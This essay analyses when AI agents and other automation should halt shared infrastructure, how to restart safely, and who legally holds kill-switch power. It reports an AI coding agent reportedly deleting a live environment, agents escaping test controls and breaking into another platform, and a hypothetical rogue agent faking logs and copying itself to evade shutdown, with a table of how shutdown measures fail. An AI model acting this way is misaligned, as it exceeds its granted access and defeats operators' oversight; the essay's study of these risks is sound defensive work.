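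Many operators didn't follow the advice. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) found that at least 9 percent of the networks measured used damping, most of them with the old defaults. Mosig's *Should You Update Your Route Flap Damping Parameters?* describes a 2021 study that applied damping rules to a week of real routing data from 25 networks. At Cisco's default level, at least one of the 25 would have cut off 29 percent of the routes in IPv4, the older internet address system, and 37 percent in IPv6, the newer one. Cisco's default was still 2,000, fifteen years after the warning. Any halting rule that ships as a default in an agent's software could linger too.

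### Facebook's engineers lose their tools

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's engineers ran a command meant to measure the available capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected every data centre instead (Facebook, 2021). A checking program should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's name servers, cut off from the data centres, then stopped announcing their addresses to the internet.

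The engineers could no longer reach the data centres remotely. The separate emergency connection was also down, and many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages depended on the name servers that had just become unreachable. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* quotes a source who told NBC there was "no internal tooling" and everyone was "just sort of standing around".

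Facebook had to send people to its data centers. To protect against intruders, the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers inside hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them. It later judged that the daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right, but slower recovery also makes a mistaken shutdown more harmful.

Reconnecting the backbone made everything reachable again, but the engineers restored the load gradually. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical equipment or crashed services under a surge of visitors. Facebook credits the gradual restoration to its "storm" drills, in which staff deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and bring it back. The drills prepared the engineers for this last part of the recovery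 but not for being locked out, because they had never practised losing the backbone.

### Amazon's long way back

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault removed all the addresses of DynamoDB, a database in northern Virginia that many other Amazon cloud services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to two copies of a program that updates the addresses. One copy checked that its plan was current but then ran so slowly that the plan was long out of date when the copy applied it. The other copy then deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed the addresses. Engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, after a little over two and a half hours. Restoring the other services took nearly twelve more hours.

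One reason was a system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's rented machines. It holds a short-term lease on each server, and the leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. Machines already running stayed up, but customers couldn't start new ones. When the database returned, the system tried to renew the leases across the whole region, but attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added a retry to the queue.

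This can go on forever. Suppose such a system can set up 100 leases a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 400 servers request leases at once, the last gets one after four minutes. If 2,000 do, only the first 500 get leases in time. The other requests expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, and the system may keep processing requests that have already expired. Amazon's engineers had no procedure for this. After several attempts, they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

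New machines then started faster than their network settings could reach them. Amazon's load balancers, which spread visitors across many machines, run health checks and stop sending visitors to a machine that fails one. Some healthy machines failed a check because their settings hadn't arrived, returned to service when they passed the next one, and then failed again. This switching slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic rule that took much larger blocks of capacity out of service.

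At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned that rule off and brought all the healthy capacity back, which ended the connection errors. They turned the rule back on at 2:09 p.m., after new machines were launching normally again. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove, similar to a cap on how many electricity customers an agent may disconnect. With the AWS limit in place, the faulty checks would still have removed healthy machines, but fewer of them.

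### Pausing a system and deleting it

Another of Amazon's automatic repairs made things worse by starting to replace machines when it couldn't finish the job. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces the machines in a customer's cluster when their credentials expire. That morning no replacements could start, so the clusters got stuck halfway through the change and customers couldn't use them. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. the next day, almost 14 hours after the main disruption had ended.

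Two months later, an AI agent was involved in a smaller outage at the same company. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, according to GeekWire. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo.

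Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event hit its cloud business. It did not say in its reply whether Kiro had deleted anything or how long the interruption lasted.

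The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. A person gave the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent reportedly used it in a drastic way. The dispute over AI's part in such failures continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents that had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

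Whoever is right about the blame, an agent's credentials should let it pause a system but not delete one. Amazon adopted part of this remedy by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. A pause, such as opening a breaker or blocking new orders, leaves everything in place, so a single command can undo it. Somebody has to rebuild a deleted system, which takes hours with a good copy and may be impossible without one. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the entire final cut of a Swedish reality series.

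Deleting and rebuilding is sometimes the right repair, but it is seldom urgent. If a live environment is doing damage, the agent can disconnect it within seconds and leave the deletion for someone to approve later. A pause can become destructive if it lasts too long, as when Amazon's leases ran out. Designers should list whatever expires or runs down during a pause, such as leases, passwords and backup batteries, and find out which will run out first.

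### Rules for the way back

An agent should restart a system only when its estimate of the probability of danger is lower than the threshold for stopping it. The formula *C*/(*C* + *L*) gives only one threshold, about 4.8 percent in the running example. If the estimate wavered between 4 and 6 percent, the agent would stop and restart the system repeatedly, and the formula leaves out the surges and retries that each restart causes. The agent might instead stop at 5 percent and restart only after the estimate has stayed below 1 percent for some minutes. Amazon's health checks had no such delay and returned a machine to service after it passed a single check. The gap between the two thresholds shouldn't be too wide, though, because a wider gap prolongs every false halt.

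Every halt also needs an expiry time, after which it ends unless renewed. Otherwise, an agent that crashes or loses its connection just after ordering a halt could leave a district without power until a person notices. The 60-minute limit in route flap damping serves this purpose. Renewal should require new evidence, or an agent with a faulty sensor could keep renewing an unnecessary halt.

Services should return in stages to avoid a surge, with a measurement after each stage, and the agent should have a restart plan before it orders the halt. The plan has to set the size of the first batch, the order of services, and the reading that would stop the restart. Halts should also expire at staggered times for the same reason. If an agent halts fifty sites at noon for exactly an hour, they will all restart at one o'clock and cause a surge.

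People must be able to end a halt with tools that don't depend on the halted system. These include passwords, logs, telephones and the agent itself, because an agent that runs on a cloud service can't help restart that service after shutting it down. Facebook's emergency connection failed along with everything else, so operators should test theirs with the main network actually switched off. An emergency connection also gives intruders another target, but operators can reduce that risk by limiting it to showing the system's state and restarting the system.

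Finally, a person or program other than the agent should approve the restart. An agent that misread the evidence when it ordered the halt will probably misread it again when deciding whether to end the halt. Amazon's engineers could see that the machines were healthy even though the automatic checks kept marking them as unhealthy. Another program with its own sensors could approve the restart after a small halt, but a person should approve it after a large one, and must be able to end the halt even if the agent objects or doesn't respond.

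### When a halt should not end by itself

The last rule conflicts with automatic expiry if time runs out before anyone approves a restart. Whether the system should then restart automatically depends on how much harm an early restart would do. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is still there, *D* the harm of restarting into it, and *W* the harm of keeping a safe system off until someone can decide. An automatic restart is better on average if *qD* < (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

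For a flapping route, *D* is small. Restoring it too early at worst makes some extra work for routers, which can soon cut it off again. If *D* is about equal to *W*, an automatic restart makes sense even when the chance that the danger remains is just under 50 percent. But if *D* is 50 times *W*, that chance has to be below about 2 percent. A timer can't detect whether a broken power line is lying across a road or a repair crew is working on it. If an operator has disconnected part of a network to contain an intruder, the intruder can wait for the timer to run out. A database that was corrupting its records will start doing so again when it restarts.

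A reasonable timer could have gone wrong in Amazon's outage. If the engineers had turned off the automatic removal of capacity for half an hour, it would have come back on at 10:06 a.m. Network settings were still arriving late until 10:36, so it might well have started removing healthy machines again. Instead, the engineers left it off until the cause cleared. AWS did the same with the program that had deleted the database's addresses, disabling it worldwide until engineers could fix the fault.

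The approver's silence is also evidence about whether the danger remains. The approver may be asleep, but the emergency may have cut the telephone lines, in which case the danger is more likely to remain. However, *W* grows with every hour the system stays off, especially if homes or hospitals depend on it.

For halts where an early restart could be disastrous, the timer should end the agent's control but leave the system off. The agent can then no longer renew or change the order, and a named person decides whether to restart, or a deputy if that person doesn't answer. Designers should decide in advance which kinds of halt work this way and which end automatically. A false halt will last longer if only a person can end it, so the agent should need stronger evidence to order this kind of halt. If the longer wait makes a false halt four times as harmful and the benefit of a needed one stays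 the same, the threshold in the running example rises from 4.8 percent to about 17 percent.

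## Who holds the power to halt: kill-switch rules and public law

Whoever orders a halt or approves a restart needs a legal right to do so. People can easily get that right for their own activity. For example, a trading firm can cancel its own orders without asking anyone, and regulators require it to have that ability. Stopping other people's activity usually requires a statute, a contract or a court order. An agent that halts shared infrastructure stops other people's activity, even if its operator owns the switch. Most existing kill-switch rules, however, deal with firms that stop their own activity.

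### Three rules for firms and exchanges

In the European Union, Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch. The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to, including orders from its individual traders, trading desks and clients. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

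Article 2 requires that the firm's compliance staff either have access to the kill switch or be able to contact, at all times, someone who does. Article 15 requires a narrower, automatic stop. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on.

Exchanges have a matching duty under Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/584 to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders. An exchange may cancel orders at the request of a member that can't delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member. The exchange can therefore act on a member's behalf or against its wishes, but this power applies to one member at a time, while market circuit breakers pause the whole market.

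The American rule acts earlier, before an order reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. Their controls must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these controls, so it can't leave customers to check themselves. A narrow exception lets a broker assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

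When a trading program malfunctions, someone has to block its new orders or disconnect it, as well as cancel its open orders. Cancelling does not undo trades that have already gone through, and a faulty program can send new orders as fast as the firm cancels the old ones.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and a setting in the new software switched it on. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

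Knight had several chances to stop the faulty orders. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. Engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

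A button that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because so many of its orders were executed almost at once. The firm needed someone with the authority to disconnect the system before anyone understood the fault. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate guidance for staff on responding to such an incident, and fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

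Citigroup had more time to stop a mistaken order in London on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1 percent of that amount, on European exchanges when the trader cancelled the order.

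The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. According to the FCA, no control rejected the whole order, and the firm's real-time monitoring escalated alerts too slowly. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the firm a total of about £62 million in 2024.

Both firms paid for halting too late. A trading firm that cancels its own orders too readily mostly hurts itself and its clients, so regulators have less reason to punish it and can reasonably push such firms to halt quickly. The same pressure on a power grid operator would be dangerous, because most of the harm from unnecessary halts would fall on the customers who lost power.

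### A switch for the whole market

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the idea of market-wide switches against faulty AI. In a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Breeden (2026) said AI capabilities appear to be accelerating and central banks must ensure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability".

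The case for such a switch rests on common-cause failure. If many firms rely on the same model and an update makes it misbehave, each firm sees only its own part of the trouble. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of this risk among members from banks, technology companies and universities. The members noted that outside suppliers may change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. They also thought AI systems could fail together even when the underlying models differ, because the systems share other weaknesses.

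Some members were wary of the remedy, giving the example of a kill switch that shuts off a system but also impedes payments across the financial system. According to the minutes, these are the members' views and not Bank policy.

Suppose a large bank uses one AI system both to trade and to screen payments for fraud. The system starts making bad trades, and the bank turns it off. Legally, the bank has stopped only its own software. But if no payment can leave without screening, its customers can't pay their suppliers or staff, and the effects spread to other banks. Because the halt prevents others from operating, it counts as a halt of shared infrastructure even though the bank owns the system, and the bank should need the stronger evidence that such a halt requires.

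A market-wide switch would do this on purpose and to many firms at once. Its holder would need to know which orders came from which model. Article 12 makes firms trace each order to an algorithm, which helps, but hundreds of differently named algorithms could use the same model from an outside supplier. Switching off that model could also remove many of the market's buyers while prices were falling. Traders who expected this might sell early, as they may before a market circuit breaker trips. A safer switch would separate a model's functions beforehand, so that a regulator could suspend its trading and leave its payment screening on.

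### What AI law requires

The law on stopping AI systems is newer and patchier than the trading rules. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, Vietnam's AI law, and two laws each from China and South Korea.

The survey leaves out laws on other activities that happen to involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and Perez says it is probably not exhaustive. The count also makes binding rules look rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots and many others are voluntary standards or company policies. Of the fifteen other national and regional instruments, seven have a binding requirement.

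Of the seven laws, only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a running AI system. The others provide for stopping a service, a licence or a flow of content. None fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

Perez also studied what has stopped harmful AI in practice. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 incidents from a public database, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents. In about 80 percent of those, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, regulators, courts and service providers stopped it 209 times, and a built-in technical cut-off did so only 32 times.

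Among cases where a stop would have been possible but was absent, 506 lacked the legal authority for one and 126 lacked the technology. Among those involving systems that acted autonomously, 30 out of 35 lacked the technology. This matters for agents because the legal authority to stop them is of little use if nobody has built a way to do it.

These figures are rough. The two models agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed, and changed five. Counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap also raised the share of legal gaps. The database contains reported harms, so it misses emergencies that somebody stopped quietly, and it can't show how often a halt would have been a mistake.

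Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act comes closest to a general stop duty. The provider of a high-risk AI system must enable the person overseeing it to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), an organisation using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button itself.

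This duty would probably apply to a halting agent too, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in running electricity, gas and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. An agent that could disconnect part of a grid would then need its own stop button. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. An operator buying an agent today therefore can't assume that it has a stop button.

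The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a railway disaster that Perez recounts shows why someone should. In July 2013, an oil train was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to maintain the air pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. The firefighters had the authority to shut the locomotive down but didn't know that the train's brakes depended on it. An agent partway through shedding load may similarly be keeping a grid stable, so its designers need to decide what happens to its unfinished orders if someone stops it.

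### The American bill

The United States has no law that lets a public authority halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create one. It would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. DW reports that the company itself would carry out the order by disabling or throttling its technical processes. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Lieu's office, describes a response that could range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

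By early October, the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and no further. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill has some safeguards against a wrong order, but not enough. Perez explains that a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. But the order would have no expiry date and no conditions for restarting. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who triggers them, what they shut off and when that is justified.

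An order to stop an AI can easily halt shared infrastructure if hospitals, banks or utilities depend on that AI. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The federal bill would make the Secretary weigh that risk when deciding which capabilities to require.

A halt can affect more people than the order required. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the security bypass that worried the government, and restored access in stages by 1 July. Anyone with the power to order a halt should find out beforehand how narrowly the party carrying it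 out can apply it.

### Why it would be hard to cut the power

If a company wouldn't or couldn't stop its AI, the government might want to cut the electricity instead. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. The paper places a power cut last in a series of measures because it is the least precise and most costly.

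| Measure | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Revoke its passwords and network access | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
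| Cut every network connection | Many internet companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators keep it running |

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisation-threatening emergency. Their example is an agent that a medium-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking and runs on rented computers. It breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding false logs to its owner. The developer has no control over it. If the private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

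Getting a court order to cut an agent's power may take too long. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that grid laws and rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. An agent might copy itself elsewhere before the order arrived. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it.

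A grid operator's power to disconnect a customer is limited in purpose as well as extent. Operators shed load in emergencies without going to court, but they do so to protect the grid, and a rogue AI in a data centre may not be endangering the grid.

Federal emergency powers don't fully fill the gap either. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that Section 202(c) of the Act gives the Energy Secretary certain powers over the temporary operation of the electricity system in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes it as a power to order the temporary *connection* of power plants and transmission lines. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*, the Secretary used it in May 2026 to let PJM, a large grid operator, tell data centres to run their backup generators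 as a last resort around the time of rolling blackouts. This reduces demand on the grid but leaves the computers running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events where backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

An agent that works for a utility can't have more authority than the utility has. If the utility may not disconnect a data centre because of the software inside it, the agent may not do so either, however good its evidence that the software is dangerous.

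### Can the holder let an agent decide?

None of these rules expressly gives an AI agent the power to order a halt. Some leave room for it and others don't.

| Rule | Who holds the power | What stops | Could an agent decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2017/589, Article 12 | Trading firm | Its own and its clients' orders | Yes, but people must be able to use the switch too |
| EU 2017/584, Article 18 | Exchange | One member's orders | Probably, in the situations listed |
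| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Broker | Its own and its customers' orders | Yes, if the broker alone controls the agent |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the AI | That AI system | Not in place of that person |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An AI company's system | The bill makes no provision for it |

Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel its orders but doesn't require a person to make each decision, so the firm could let an agent cancel orders when it detects a fault. The American rule is harder to satisfy if the agent runs on another company's model. A broker that can't prevent the supplier from changing the model may struggle to show that it has exclusive control of its safeguards. The broker could freeze the version it uses, or have the agent propose halts to a simpler program that the broker controls completely.

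AI companies are already moving towards letting software shut down their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures would stop OpenAI's own agents, so a false halt would mostly waste the company's own time. That is a sensible place to start, but it sets no precedent for stopping anyone else's activity.

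Chemical plants offer a closer comparison, because a bad shutdown there can injure the neighbours. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns at these plants to "qualified operators". After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An agent could easily take the employee's role, since a recommendation doesn't shut anything down by itself. Letting an agent take the operator's role would require changing the rule, or at least interpreting "qualified" broadly.

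Yet the same plants have automatic systems that shut them down when a pressure or temperature crosses a threshold. The law accepts these because engineers choose the threshold beforehand and have to show that it is adequate. An agent that only carries out a written criterion fits this model well, but one that judges for itself whether there is an emergency does not, because nobody has approved the threshold implied by its learned values. An operator could bring such an agent closer to the model by writing down which kinds of emergency it may act on, how large a halt it may order, and what independent reading must confirm the danger. The agent would still use judgment, but within limits that a named person had approved.

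Public powers are harder to delegate, because the people they affect can usually demand reasons from whoever used them. American law often requires officials to get a court order first. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger, for example, can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a judge to act. Officials have more freedom where delay would kill people. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own emergency order before anyone had established the cause. The order came three days after the second crash and let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, so people had time to make the decision without a machine. The argument for delegation is much stronger on a grid that could collapse within seconds, before anyone could decide what to do.

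### Who answers for a wrong halt?

Article 4 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 makes a trading firm fully responsible for its obligations even when it buys its trading software or hardware from someone else. If the firm's agent wrongly cancelled clients' orders, the firm couldn't avoid responsibility to the regulator by blaming the supplier, although it might recover money from the supplier under their contract.

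The law is much less clear when an AI halts other people's activity. Perez finds that AI laws leave liability for a wrongful stop unresolved. Older laws punish misuse. London's railway byelaws, for example, make it an offence to use an emergency alarm "without reasonable cause", and in 1933 the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty. Such penalties deter some pranksters, though one British operator still counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. A fine can't deter an AI agent, so it has to fall on whoever gave the agent its authority, chose its limits or ignored signs that it was unreliable.

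Courts can cancel a public authority's halt, but that may not help the people it has already hurt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later ruled was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If a halt lasts only minutes, a court can only decide afterwards who should pay.

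Who pays for the harm will affect how an owner sets an agent's threshold for halting. The running example's threshold of about 4.8 percent assumes that a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one. If the owner must pay for all the harm from false halts but only a tenth of the harm from missed ones, the threshold that costs the owner least rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent, and the agent will fail to halt in many emergencies. If the owner instead pays for all the harm from missed halts and a tenth of the harm from false ones, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent, and the agent will black out districts on weak evidence.

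Making the owner pay the full cost of both needless and missed halts would, in principle, restore the right threshold for halting. But a missed halt could cause a national blackout, and paying for that would bankrupt almost any company. The cost of a missed halt would also be hard to prove, since nobody knows for certain what an earlier halt would have prevented.

A better rule would judge a decision to halt by the evidence available at the time. Punishing Network Rail for stopping trains over the fake bridge picture, for example, would encourage the next controller to wait. If an operator followed approved limits, used independent evidence and kept the halt small, it shouldn't face a penalty just because there turned out to be no emergency. The customers who lost power could still receive compensation from a fund that all grid users pay into, since they all benefit when an agent halts in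 time. An operator that skipped those precautions should itself pay for the damage.

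## Whether a human must approve the halt

An operator with the legal right to let an agent halt shared infrastructure still has to decide whether a person must approve each halt. Approval can catch mistakes only if the person has time to review the evidence before the damage is done.

### How much time there is

| Danger | Time to act | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | Milliseconds | Choose the relay's settings beforehand |
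| Falling grid frequency or runaway voltage | Seconds | Choose the stages of the response beforehand |
| Market crash or spreading network fault | Minutes | Approve or veto, if already on duty |
| Overloaded power lines heating up | Tens of minutes | Check the evidence, then decide |
| Storm or power shortage in the forecast | Hours | Compare options and consult the people affected |

These times are approximate, and an emergency can move up the table as it worsens, which happened in Spain in 2025. Waiting can be expensive even when there are minutes to spare. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

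An AI agent can also be too slow. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, so relays will probably continue to handle actions needed within milliseconds. An agent's speed is most useful when there are between a few seconds and a few minutes to act, because a model may be able to compare a dozen sources in that time when a person could not.

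*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack on a power grid, where a defence system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds but authorising this takes minutes or longer. The paper calls this mismatch a "governance latency gap". It proposes that people decide in advance which actions the system may take, how long each may last unless a human renews it, and when the system must *escalate*, or pass the decision to a human. The system could cut off the substation's network traffic by itself, but only a person could authorise physical switching, which could black out customers.

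The proposal is untested, since Yazdinejad and colleagues illustrate it with an invented scenario. One of its rules is also poorly suited to halts. The system must ask for authorisation or continue with reduced powers when its confidence falls too low or the possible harm gets too high. That is cautious for most actions, but the system may miss a necessary halt if nobody answers in time.

### The agencies and the central banker

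The strictest official advice comes from CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies of five other countries. In guidance announced on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025), they say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

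In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed instead. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift at the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

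The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Breeden was discussing agents that trade or shop for people, and her examples included booking a holiday and refilling a fridge. Having to approve every such purchase would remove the benefit of having an agent. That reasoning doesn't extend to closing a stock market, which is a rare decision with huge effects. Breeden did not say whether a person would have to operate the market-wide kill switches she mentioned.

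The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so their advice doesn't cover a pause in share trading. Their strongest wording is about language models, not the small predictive models that some industrial controllers already run. They also ask operators only to limit AI control without a human, not to ban it.

The agencies' advice and Breeden's argument would conflict over an agent that had to black out part of a city within thirty seconds. The agencies' advice points towards leaving that job to conventional automation. Breeden's argument, if extended to power grids, would point towards letting the agent act under strong rules set in advance. For now the agencies have the better case on grids, because relays have a long record there and language-model agents have none. But their worry that models invent information should weaken as models improve, while a person will never be able to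 review a thirty-second emergency properly.

### When a review is worth the delay

Suppose an agent has enough evidence to justify a halt, and its operator must decide whether it should halt at once or ask a person first. As before, *p* is the probability of an emergency, *C* is the loss a false halt causes, and *L* is the loss a needed halt prevents. Human review takes *T* minutes.

If there is no emergency, the review can save the cost of a false halt. A reviewer who catches a share *r* of false alarms saves *rC* on average. If there is an emergency, the review does harm in two ways. Each minute of waiting costs *h*, and there is a chance *m* that the reviewer wrongly vetoes the halt and loses *L*. The review is worthwhile if

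(1 − *p*)*rC* > *p*(*hT* + *mL*).

Suppose an alarm is as likely to be true as false (*p* = 0.5), and the reviewer catches 80 percent of false alarms but wrongly vetoes 5 percent of needed halts. A false halt does 10 units of harm, a needed halt prevents 100, and each minute of delay to a needed halt adds 1. Review then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units of expected harm and adds 0.5 × (*T* + 5), where *T* is the length of the review in minutes, including the time to reach the reviewer. Review therefore reduces expected harm only if it takes less than three minutes.

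Wrong vetoes account for most of the harm in this example. If the reviewer made them only 1 percent of the time, the review could take up to seven minutes. If the probability of an emergency were 62 percent or more, even an instant review would cause more harm through wrong vetoes than it would prevent by avoiding false halts.

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, but often it doesn't. If an overloaded line will trip in four minutes and bring down the grid, a three-minute review adds no damage, but a five-minute review ends after the grid has failed. An agent that can estimate the deadline should tell the reviewer.

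### The load that nobody shed

People can miss an emergency even when they have an hour to act. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, stopped working shortly after 14:14. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that nobody in the control room realised this for over an hour. The first of the utility's major power lines failed at 15:05 without setting off an alarm.

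Other people kept calling FirstEnergy's operators with clues. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called about a line that had briefly tripped, and one operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarm. A nuclear plant operator called three times in eleven minutes about voltage swings. FirstEnergy's operators shared few of these clues with each other, and some thought the trouble must be on someone else's system.

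Another delay shows how a sensible check can use up the time available. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM, a regional grid operator, to have 350 megawatts of power transfers cut to relieve an overloaded line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators tried to confirm why AEP needed so much. The line tripped for good six minutes later, before they had finished. A faster answer would hardly have helped here, because investigators found that cutting those transfers would have done little to relieve the overload; FirstEnergy needed to disconnect customers instead.

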